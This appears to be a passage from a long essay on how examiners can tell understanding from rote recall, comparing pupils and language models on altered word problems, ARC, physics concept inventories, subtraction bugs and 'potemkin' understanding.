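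This difference is real, and the ordinary test missed it. It is less clear that the college students would have learned faster afterward, as Bransford and Schwartz presume from the quality of the questions. A stricter experiment would give both groups the same material on eagles and then test them again.

### Changing the problem for a model

Max Wertheimer distinguished thinking that reproduces what someone has learned from *productive* thinking, which reorganises a problem until its structure is clear. Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, reports that some cognitive psychologists thought theories of association could explain the first kind fairly well but the second less easily. They thought the same of connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. Language models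 are very large networks of this kind, so researchers who give them altered problems are in effect testing that view.

The smallest alteration changes only names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, into templates by replacing names and quantities with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of children. Each template produced 50 versions of its question, all solved by the same steps, which made 50 tests of 100 questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o, then one of the strongest.

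Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed out that each model's score varied widely between test papers. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart. This variation shows that the models were unreliable, but careless arithmetic could produce it as easily as a memorised method. A candidate who randomly slips on one question in five would have scores with a standard deviation of 4 points on 100-question papers, and the best and worst of 50 such papers would typically be about 18 points apart. The lower scores on altered questions are harder to explain by carelessness, but leaked questions could explain them, as they could the drops on GSM1k.

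Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered models' accuracy by up to 65%. For example, a problem about how much paint a decorator used in a week might mention that three of the tins had dented lids. Showing the models solved examples with similar distractions did not eliminate the drop. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

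A harder test is to change the problem so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues did this in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) with 279 of the most difficult questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They wrote two altered versions of each question, with equally small changes in wording. The original method could still solve the first version but not the second. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the second versions than on the originals. Some of the models' errors came from applying the old method without checking whether it still fitted. Skemp's pupil made the same mistake when he counted decimal places in a division.

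In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a *counterfactual* form that kept the task but changed the usual assumptions. In one counterfactual task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. In another, the models worked with a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. In a third, they judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

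A model could fail such a task just because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simple question to check that the model was following it. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 38, for example, should be 40. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. This conclusion is more careful than Mirzadeh and colleagues' and fits both sets of results better, because a model with no general ability should have failed the altered versions completely.

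These models are now outdated, and the newer evidence is mixed. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recreates the irrelevant-clause test and adds a control that the original lacked. Besides clauses that look relevant, it inserts plain filler of similar length, some of it containing a number. Filler without a number made no detectable difference, so the extra length was not the problem. Filler with a number lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning and by 7 when they did not. Clauses that looked relevant lowered it one and a half to two times as much, or by about 10 points. An irrelevant number therefore reduces accuracy by itself, and reduces it further when the clause gives a plausible reason to use the number.

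*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses a counterfactual design much like Wu and colleagues'. Models must answer questions from data tables in which some values contradict well-known facts. GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did equally well on true and altered tables when it only had to read one cell. This serves as a comprehension check, because it shows that the model could read and report a surprising value. It scored 10 points lower on altered tables than on true ones when it had to combine information, and 19 points lower on the most complex questions. The model apparently relied more on familiar facts as the reasoning got longer. Stronger models also had a gap, but a smaller one.

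*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks six models to work out the consequences of a changed premise and answer in free text. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six fell well short of full marks. This shortfall is much weaker evidence of a failure to transfer than a gap between scores on two matched versions of a question would be, because a well-informed person would also leave out some of the consequences.

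### Altered problems can be harder for people too

A drop in score on altered problems counts against understanding only if the scores of people who understand the subject would not drop as far. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends on the two versions being similarly hard, and they chose their number bases with that in mind. But most adults who add fluently in base 10 would be slow and make mistakes in base 9, and nobody would conclude that they do not understand addition.

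Psychologists have measured how often practice leads people to overlook a simpler method. The National Research Council gives results from the water-jar problems of Abraham and Edith Luchins, in which people use three jars to measure out a given amount of water. In one set of practice problems, the answer was always to fill the second jar, then pour off the first jar once and the third jar twice. The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. On problems like this, 74% of adults who had done the practice set used the long method, compared with none of those who had not. All of them could subtract 3 from 23, so those who used the long method did so out of habit, not because they lacked understanding.

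The two cases are not quite parallel, because the adults who used the long method still got the right answer and the models in *MATH-Perturb* did not. But the jar problems do show that a person can use a familiar procedure and still understand a simpler one.

Irrelevant clauses raise a different problem because they can make a question ambiguous. Pupils learn from years of word problems that every number in the question is there to be used. Someone who reads about dented tins in a maths question may reasonably suspect that the dents matter, perhaps because the decorator sent those tins back. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data, too, contained mostly problems with only the necessary information. Such a clause is a fair test of understanding if the construct includes deciding what is relevant in a messy real situation, but it adds construct-irrelevant variance if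 the examiner only wants to know whether the candidate understands multiplication.

A 10-point drop on the new version of a question could be a sign that the model memorised methods, or the new version could just be harder. To find out which, testers can give both versions to people who know the subject, with enough time, and compare the drop in their scores with the model's. Zhang and colleagues did something like this when they timed people on GSM8K and GSM1k.

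### How far is far for a model?

Whether transfer is near or far depends on how far the question is from what the candidate has studied. A teacher knows that the class has studied upright parallelograms but not leaning ones, so a leaning one is a step beyond the lesson. An examiner usually has no such record of what a language model was trained on, so that distance is hard to judge even when the pair of questions is perfectly matched.

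Examiners can be badly misled if they use human standards to judge how far a model has transferred an idea. For Gick and Holyoak's students, using the fortress story to solve the tumour problem was far transfer. But psychology books print the two side by side and explain the connection. A model trained on such books could give the converging-rays solution from memory, and an examiner who knew only the human results would mistake this for far transfer. Examiners can also underestimate how far a model has to transfer what it learned. Writing in an invented language with reversed word order might seem a small step to a linguist but be a very large one for a model trained on hardly any text like it.

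Wu and colleagues used how common each altered condition is in the world as a rough substitute for knowledge of the training data. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, for example, but hardly anyone uses bases 9 and 11. Guitarists often lower one string for drop-D tuning, and other altered tunings are rarer. Wu and colleagues used "counterfactual" to mean only less common than the default, and they were careful not to claim that the altered rules were absent from the training data. Base 9 addition appears in textbooks, and the chess variant Chess960 includes the swapped knights and bishops.

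A developer with access to the training data could do better, but searching it for similar wording, as in the contamination checks for *IronLLM*, would not be enough. Two problems can have the same solution but share hardly any words, as the fortress and tumour problems do. To measure transfer distance properly, the developer would have to search for similar methods, and deciding which methods are similar already takes some understanding of the subject.

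François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, went further in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that a score on a task means little until we know what the candidate started with. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task, and the result will not show how well the system copes with anything else. His example is chess. No one is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn other things. A chess program may play well using methods that are useless for anything but chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

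People can also acquire narrow skills through practice. The National Research Council describes a college student who practised memorising strings of digits for over a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. He grouped the digits into running times, which he knew well. When the experimenters switched to letters, he was back to about seven. Chollet's assumption about people is a good rule of thumb for skills like chess, but it can fail for someone who has trained hard on one narrow task.

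Chollet's argument is also more directly about intelligence than about understanding. A pupil who needs three years to grasp fractions has learned inefficiently but may understand them as well as a classmate who needed a week. Likewise, a model that needed millions of worked examples could end up able to use, explain and adapt an idea. Examiners should still take from Chollet that heavy preparation gives a candidate more ways to pass without understanding. The more a developer has trained a model on a kind of task, the weaker a high score on that task is as evidence of understanding.

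Chollet built a test on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the candidate must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object. Language models did poorly on ARC for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on private puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which is legitimate but also a modest case of what Chollet calls buying skill. The foundation released a harder version in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on it by February 2026.

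Each private puzzle has its own rule, so models must be doing more than repeating solutions they have seen. The scores don't show how much of their success came from practice with puzzles of this type. The foundation has since developed a version made of small interactive games without instructions, where the player has to discover the goal by trying things. This is close to the test Bransford and Schwartz asked for, which would measure how well a candidate learns when it has something to learn from.

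### Open problems in mathematics

If nobody has ever solved a problem, its solution cannot be in a model's training data, so an examiner can use the problem without knowing what the data contains.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

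To use the odds rule, examiners need the pass rate of a rote learner, which they usually cannot find out. Here it is practically zero. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, and memorised text could not have supplied one. Luck does not explain the proof either, because a checker that rejects any invalid step will not accept plausible guesswork. So the proof is about as strong as evidence against pure recall can be. New proofs normally build on known results, but using those results to reach a new conclusion is what examiners mean by transfer.

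It is less clear whether Claude or Alpöge made the transfer. In an account that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If the decisive step was noticing that some distant piece of mathematics was relevant, it matters which of them noticed it. The share of Gick and Holyoak's students who solved the problem rose from 20% to 92% once they were told that a story they knew might help, and an expert's suggestion of where to look may be a much better hint than that. A model that writes in Lean can also test a step and try another if it fails, which is the opposite of sequestered problem solving. The proof is therefore a better example of productive work with good resources than of what a model can do unaided.

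One success also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, but a test with many questions can. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard math problems, some at research level. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and Epoch keeps most of them unpublished. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, these problems have known answers, which could have leaked. OpenAI paid for much of the collection and had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. But a model from a developer without that access would have had no solutions to recite.

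An examiner would not need to check whether a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could solve a school word problem with an irrelevant number in it. People learn mathematics in roughly the same order, and those who reach the top have nearly always mastered what lies below. As in Chollet's chess argument, success at the harder task gives no such assurance about a model. Developers train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and mathematics has an endless supply of these, so models could be much better at mathematics than at subjects where answers are harder to mark. In *The Illusion of What If*, all the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others, which may be a sign of such unevenness, although the paper's own explanation is that science has more stable mechanisms to reason from. The proof shows that a model working with a mathematician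 can go beyond what it has met in number theory, but an examiner would need separate tests to find out whether it can do the same with supply and demand, or with light reflected from a bay.

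## What do wrong answers reveal about how a candidate thinks?

Examiners who set unfamiliar problems mostly want to know whether the candidate gets them right, but a particular wrong answer can also be evidence of how the candidate thinks. Suppose a child works out 52 − 37 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The child gets 7 − 2 = 5 in the units and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens, and writes 25. An examiner who suspects this method can predict that the child will get 58 − 23 right, because each bottom digit is smaller than the one above it, and will write 57 for 81 − 38.

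Researchers call a faulty procedure like this a *bug*, after the term for an error in a computer program. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer system that identifies a pupil's bugs, so that a teacher can learn why the pupil makes mistakes and not just which answers are wrong.

Teachers can easily miss a bug. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic mistakes were random. In fact, whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191, because 5 + 8 = 13 gave him a 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave another 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the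 final answer, assumed that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, set a strict standard for diagnosing a pupil's bug. The diagnosis must predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. They accept a bug only if it reproduces the pupil's answers to a whole test, which random slips would hardly ever do. They compiled a catalogue of dozens of subtraction bugs from several thousand tests. The table applies three of these bugs to the same problems.

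| Problem | Correct answer | Takes the smaller digit from the larger | Borrows, but leaves the next column unchanged | Copies the bottom digit when the top digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 62 − 44 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 18 |
| 80 − 27 | 53 | 67 | 63 | 67 |

Two different bugs can produce the answer 25, so the examiner's first guess about the child may have been wrong. The second problem would show which bug the child has. A diagnostic test therefore needs problems on which the suspected bugs give different answers, and a teacher who picks problems at random may never tell the bugs apart.

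Brown and VanLehn trace bugs to gaps in what a pupil has learned. A pupil who does not know how to borrow gets stuck when the top digit is smaller, and improvises. Some pupils swap the two digits, others write 0, and others abandon the problem. Skemp's pupil did something similar when he extended his rule for decimal places to division.

Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors, including Brown and Burton's, failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have been careless, and others may have switched between procedures. So even for subtraction, it is only partly true that a wrong idea produces predictable wrong answers.

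### How to build a concept inventory

A physics student's mistakes rarely follow from a procedure that an examiner can run digit by digit, so designers of concept inventories start by interviewing students or asking them to answer in their own words. They collect the most common wrong ideas, then write multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option, or *distractor*, is the answer that someone with one of those ideas would give. Experts review the questions, and a trial with students shows which ones fail to separate strong candidates from weak ones. The designers also interview students about their answers to check that students pick each option for the expected reason.

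*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents the best-known concept inventory. It divides Newton's concept of force into six dimensions: the description of motion, each of the three laws of motion, the way several forces on one object combine, and the different kinds of force, such as friction and gravity. It also lists 28 misconceptions and the answer options that suggest each one. A common misconception is that a moving object carries an inner force, or impetus, and keeps going until that force runs out. By Newton's first law, an object needs no force to keep moving at a steady speed in a straight line.

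In one question, a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and pupils have to compare the forces the two exert on each other. By Newton's third law the forces are equal, and the car suffers more because it has less mass. But in regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, 73% of pupils said before the course that the truck exerts the greater force, and 66% still said so afterwards. In another question, a small car pushes a broken-down truck and is speeding up. Most pupils thought that the car exerts the greater force, 62% before the course and 69% after it. Hestenes and colleagues attribute both answers to the idea that an interaction is a struggle which the more forceful side wins. In the collision the heavier vehicle seems more forceful, and in the push the vehicle with its engine running does.

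Good distractors also make a right answer stronger evidence of understanding. Before the course, only 8% of these pupils answered the pushing question correctly, although blind guessing among five options would give 20%. Suppose 90% of pupils who understand the third law answer correctly, compared with 8% of those who do not. By the odds rule, a right answer then multiplies the odds of understanding by about 11. If pupils who do not understand the law guessed blindly instead of being drawn to the distractors, a right answer would multiply the odds by only 4.5.

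Even so, Hestenes and colleagues consider errors on the inventory more informative than correct choices. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers, those who had the relevant concept had rarely chosen a distractor, but students had fairly often chosen the right option for a wrong reason. One question about combining forces turned out to be nearly useless, because students who believed that the stronger force wins could reach the right answer as easily as those who used Newton's laws. The researchers therefore treat a score below about 80% as an upper limit on a student's understanding. They take 80% as the threshold for Newtonian thinking, and they expect only a Newtonian thinker to answer correctly across the whole test with no more than an occasional lapse.

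Later researchers tested whether the wrong answers tend to occur together as the 28 misconceptions imply. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, analysed more than 4,500 sets of answers from before a course and a similar number from after it, looking for wrong answers that the same students tended to choose. They found nine groups before the course and eleven after it. Most matched known misconceptions, and the rest arose because some questions share a diagram or description. This supports the designers' view, but Wells and colleagues point out that it does not rule out a rival theory, *knowledge in pieces*, which holds that students have many small fragments of knowledge and that the details of a question determine which ones they use. A student might then treat two questions differently even though a physicist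 would see the same problem in both.

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used the inventory and its predecessor to compare teaching methods. He collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who took one of the tests before and after the course. To compare classes with different starting points, he calculated what share of the possible improvement each class achieved:

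normalised gain = (average after − average before) ÷ (100 − average before)

The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures and standard exercises, had an average gain of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. At these rates, a class that began at 40% would finish at about 54% in a traditional course and 69% in an interactive one. Hake asked teachers to send in their results and acknowledges that this favoured successful courses, so the difference may be partly due to selection. But the low figure for traditional courses fits the Arizona results, and Hestenes and colleagues warn that students with only moderate scores on the inventory may still get good grades in physics. Hake also reports that most physicists would accept that a low score shows a lack of understanding, but they disagree about whether a high score shows that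 a student has a unified concept of force.

*Two-tier questions* help detect right answers chosen for wrong reasons. The candidate chooses an answer, then chooses a reason from a list that includes common wrong ideas. A pupil might correctly say that a truck and a car exert equal forces on each other when they collide, but choose "they were travelling at the same speed" as the reason. The examiner gives credit only when both choices are right. Four-tier tests also ask how sure the candidate is of each choice, which helps to separate a firmly held misconception from a guess. A candidate may still recognise the right reason in a list without being able to produce it, and some students can state a law but not use it.

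### GPT-4o on 54 inventories

Concept inventories are attractive tests for language models because they require little calculation and researchers have already given them to thousands of students. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave 54 of them, covering 35 languages, to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They submitted every question three times, using screenshots so that the model would get the same diagrams as a student.

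GPT-4o averaged 71% in English. In every subject except laboratory skills, it did better than the average undergraduate who had taken a relevant course. Test designers aim for questions of medium difficulty, on which students average around 50%, so beating that average is a modest achievement. Many of the tests had also been available for years, and the researchers could not rule out that some of them were in GPT-4o's training data.

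The model had the most trouble with questions that required it to read a picture. It answered 49% of these correctly, compared with 81% of text-only questions and 79% of those with a picture that merely repeated the text. This makes it hard to interpret the result on the test about mirrors and lenses, the only one that the researchers scored as a two-tier test. GPT-4o scored 27% in English, compared with a published student average of 18%, but the test depends so heavily on diagrams that the score is weak evidence of whether the model knew the right reasons.

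GPT-4o also tended to repeat its mistakes. When it got a question wrong all three times, it chose the same distractor each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from random choice among four distractors. A misconception could produce this consistency, as could misreading a diagram the same way each time. Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4o chose the distractors that students favour.

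### A test the models had not seen

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, did make that comparison, using questions that are very unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Their inventory has 21 questions on relativity in classical mechanics (how motion looks to moving observers). Researchers at the University of Trento had developed it in Italian and given it to 267 first-year physics students. Neither the questions nor the answers were online when the chatbots were tested in December 2025 and January 2026.

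Tufino and colleagues submitted an English translation of each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model. They asked the models to describe the picture, then explain the physics, then choose an answer. They read all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones, and recorded whether the description was accurate, whether the physics was right, and whether the choice followed from the two. This method classifies what the models wrote, which may differ from how they arrived at their answers.

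GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage in the main test because it ran without extended reasoning, while the Gemini models kept theirs. The researchers wanted every model to have the same randomness setting, and OpenAI allowed this only with extended reasoning switched off. The table includes a later run in which GPT-5.2 used its highest reasoning setting.

| Correct answers | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
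|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 questions | 62% | 97% | 89% | 73% | 86% |
| Drone crossing a river | 84% | 93% | 40% | 0% | 13% |
| Liquid sliding down a smooth slope | 21% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 90% |
| Liquid sliding down a rough slope | 39% | 57% | 33% | 3% | 13% |
| Pendulum in free fall | 31% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

All three models answered 11 of the questions correctly nearly every time. The questions were new, so the models could not have memorized the answers, although the physics is standard textbook material. Their errors were concentrated on a few questions, some of which students found easy.

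In the drone question, Roberto sits on a bridge and Alice passes on a boat moving steadily along the river. A drone flies straight across the river, and the candidate must compare its speed relative to Alice with its speed relative to Roberto. Seen from the boat, the drone both crosses the river and falls behind, so its speed relative to Alice is always greater. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the drone's speed is 4 metres per second relative to Roberto and 5 relative to Alice. GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that the comparison was impossible without knowing the speeds.

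GPT-5.2 chose this option because it misread the drawing. Its responses described the drone as flying partly along the river, in the direction of the boat, in which case the answer would depend on the speeds, and they combined the velocities correctly. A teacher would suspect that a student who chose the same option did not know how velocities combine. Extended reasoning hardly helped on this question, but it removed the errors on the pendulum question, where GPT-5.2 had got the physics wrong.

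### The word "comoving"

The gap between GPT-5.2 and the students was just as wide on the first question of the inventory, which 87% of students answered correctly and GPT-5.2 got wrong in 97% of runs. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the model lacked one of the most basic ideas in the subject.

The cause was a word in the English translation. The translators had written "comoving" for the Italian *solidale al corpo*, which means fixed to the body. GPT-5.2 interpreted "comoving" in a specialised sense from Einstein's theory of relativity. When Tufino and colleagues replaced the word with "attached" and ran the question again, GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word.

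Because the researchers changed only the word, the experiment is good evidence that the word caused most of the errors. The remaining 20% suggests a further difficulty, which the researchers also attribute to how the model interpreted the language. In Messick's terms, the translation had added construct-irrelevant variance, which affected only one of the three models. The students did not face this wording problem because "comoving" was not in the Italian version. Tufino and colleagues exclude the original result from their overall scores and use the run with "attached" instead.

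### Do models choose the students' favourite distractors?

AI models' most common wrong answers mostly do not match those of students. Tufino and colleagues list the most common distractor for each question among the students and for each model. In 20 cases a model got a question wrong at least once, and in 7 of them its most common wrong choice was also the students' most common. Choosing among four distractors at random would produce about 5 matches. All 7 matches come from questions that the model usually got right. In the 9 cases where a model chose one distractor in at least 40% of its runs, that distractor was never the students' most common wrong choice.

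The researchers also found that the models' wrong answers were concentrated on a single option, while the students' were spread over several, which they take as a sign of different mechanisms. That inference is weaker, because the study compares 30 runs of one model with single answers from 267 different people. If a whole class chose the same wrong answer, Hestenes and colleagues would suspect that someone had taught the students the test. But 30 runs of GPT-5.2 are more like one student answering the same question 30 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, and that student might be just as consistent. A fair comparison would need many different models or repeated answers from each student.

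*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) came closer to this by testing 18 open models from four developers on more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions in reading, American history and economics. Examination bodies had published how many people chose each option. For every question, the researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to each of the four answer letters, averaged over different orders of the options. Large models put nearly all the probability on one option, so the researchers spread it out to match the human figures as closely as possible.

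They then compared the models with a simple formula that gives the right answer a fixed advantage and the three distractors equal probability. Models that tend towards the same mistakes as people should predict human choices better than this formula does. Only a few of the largest models did, and only on one set of reading questions for intermediate learners of English. Question difficulty was also much more similar between models than between models and people. On some history questions for fourth-graders, certain models gave the right answer a higher probability when fewer children knew it.

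The models were fairly small and answered without written reasoning, and ordinary exam distractors, unlike those in an inventory, do not come from research on misconceptions. But the two studies tested different models on different subjects with different methods, and both found that models' errors did not follow the human pattern. That gives an examiner enough reason not to assume that a model will choose the distractors that mislead people.

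### Why a high score rules out less

A distractor can only detect a wrong idea that the designers anticipated. Pupils who believe that the heavier vehicle exerts more force will find that answer among the options and choose it. A candidate with a wrong idea that no student has ever expressed will not find its answer there and has to choose another option.

In the pendulum question, GPT-5.2 concluded in 40% of its runs that the weight would move in a straight line, then chose a parabola as the closest option. The marking scheme counted this as a belief in parabolic motion, which the model had not expressed. In other cases, the forced choice hid an error. For the liquid on a rough slope, GPT-5.2 said in one response that the surface would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible, but it still chose the correct option because it had also misread the picture. For the smooth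 slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the picture inaccurately in 23 of 30 runs but chose the right answer every time, because the mistake concerned one of the wrong options.

Passing the question about the car pushing the truck is strong evidence of understanding in pupils, because only about 8% of those without the concept pass it. Pupils without the concept tend to think of the push as a struggle and choose the distractor that fits this idea. A model without the concept might not share this tendency. Books and papers on physics teaching also describe these misconceptions as wrong, so a model may have learned to avoid the well-known mistakes without learning much else about forces. If it could rule out three of the four distractors this way and guessed between the remaining two options, it would pass half the time. By the odds rule, a pass would then multiply the odds of understanding by 1.8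 instead of 11.

For the same reason, the 80% threshold may not hold for models. Hestenes and colleagues expect only someone who thinks in Newtonian terms to choose correctly across the whole test, but a model that had merely learned to recognise and reject the students' misconceptions might do so too. Low scores also need careful interpretation, since GPT-5.2 failed the drone question because of a drawing and the "comoving" question because of a word. A wider question is whether an inventory score measures the same quality in people and in models.

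### What a catalogue of model errors would need

Examiners could build distractors for models as they did for students, by starting from the mistakes the models make. To find those mistakes, they would need free-text answers, because a list of options written for people would hide any mistake it didn't include. They would also need many models and many questions. Brown and VanLehn drew on thousands of pupils' tests before new subtraction bugs became rare.

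The same wrong answer can have several causes, as 25 does for 52 − 37, so collecting wrong answers would not be enough. The studies of inventories suggest how to tell the causes apart. An examiner can describe the picture in words, replace a suspicious term, or put the question in another language, and see whether the error disappears. Repeating the question many times distinguishes a persistent error from an occasional slip. The examiner should then state the suspected wrong idea precisely enough to predict the model's answers to new questions. If the predictions fail, the idea does not belong in the catalogue, even if it fits the answers that suggested it.

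The catalogue might go out of date quickly. Misconceptions about motion are so stable in people that Hestenes and colleagues tell teachers they needn't repeat the interviews with every class, and the idea of impetus is older than Galileo. Tufino and colleagues provide some early evidence on how stable models' errors are. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro less than four months after its release, so the researchers repeated the test on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average score rose by only about 5 percentage points, but results on some questions changed much more. On one, the old model had chosen the same distractor in 87% of runs, and the new model was right every time. On the drone question, accuracy fell from 40% to 17%.

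Some of this may be due to the settings, because the researchers also changed the randomness and the reasoning level. When they changed only the randomness for Gemini 3 Flash, its accuracy on the rough-slope question fell from 57% to 23%. The kind of error may also have changed over a longer period. Tufino and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wheeler and Scherr in which ChatGPT's wrong answers often did mirror students' misconceptions, though on a different test. Each entry in a catalogue would therefore need to record the model version and settings, and an examiner would have to check that the error still occurred before writing a distractor for it.

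## If a model explains a concept correctly, can it use the concept?

Teachers often rely most on asking pupils to explain an idea, usually "in your own words", and multiple-choice tests leave this out. Asking for different words is meant to stop pupils from reciting a definition from memory, as Feynman's students could with Brewster's angle. To reword a sentence correctly, a pupil has to know which changes preserve its meaning. One who has only memorised "for every action there is an equal and opposite reaction" may turn it into "whatever you do to people, they'll do the opposite to you", which shows the teacher that the pupil hasn't understood the physics.

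Good explanations also seem to go with good problem-solving. Chi, Bassok and colleagues, in *Self-Explanations* (1989), recorded what eight college students said aloud as they studied worked examples of mechanics problems. According to a follow-up report, *The Content of Self-Explanations*, the students read four chapters of a physics textbook before studying the examples, then solved problems. Textbook solutions tend to give the steps without the reasons. They may include splitting a force into two components, for example, without explaining when this helps. The students who solved problems well gave many explanations that supplied these missing conditions. According to the follow-up report, this built general knowledge that helped complete their partial understanding of the principles.

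Eight students are too few to show how strong this link is, and those who already understood more may simply have had more to say. But the study suggests that an examiner should check whether an explanation adds something the example left out, as the good students' explanations did, because a paraphrase doesn't have to.

Paraphrase is a much weaker safeguard against rote learning with a language model than with a pupil. The model's training text contains standard definitions in many wordings, and models easily produce new ones. Suppose that 90% of pupils who understand a concept can explain it in their own words, but only 15% of rote learners can. A good explanation then multiplies the odds that a pupil understands the concept by 90/15, or six. If models can explain the concept 90% of the time whether or not they understand it, a good explanation is no evidence of understanding.

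### Keystone questions and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of when a few questions are enough to establish understanding. An examiner can't check every use of a concept, but rarely needs to when testing people, because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

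The theory treats an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that takes any relevant piece of text, such as a possible example, and returns 1 if the text is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it is not. Only one interpretation is correct, and people hold only a few of the logically possible wrong ones. A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions that nobody with a wrong interpretation would get all right.

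Prime numbers are a simple example. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Suppose people misunderstand the concept in only three ways. Some think 1 is prime, some think 2 is not, and some think every odd number above 1 is prime. Otherwise, they classify numbers correctly. The numbers 1, 2 and 9 are then a keystone set.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
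| Understands primes | not prime | prime | not prime | not prime |
| Thinks 1 is prime | **prime** | prime | not prime | not prime |
| Thinks 2 is not prime | not prime | **not prime** | not prime | not prime |
| Thinks all odd numbers above 1 are prime | not prime | prime | **prime** | **prime** |
| Thinks all numbers ending in 7 are prime | not prime | prime | not prime | **prime** |

Each of the three misconceptions produces a mistake (in bold) on exactly one of the keystone numbers, so an examiner who dropped any one question would miss one misconception. The last candidate has a wrong idea that, by assumption, no person holds. It answers all three questions correctly but classifies 27, which is 3 × 9, as prime.

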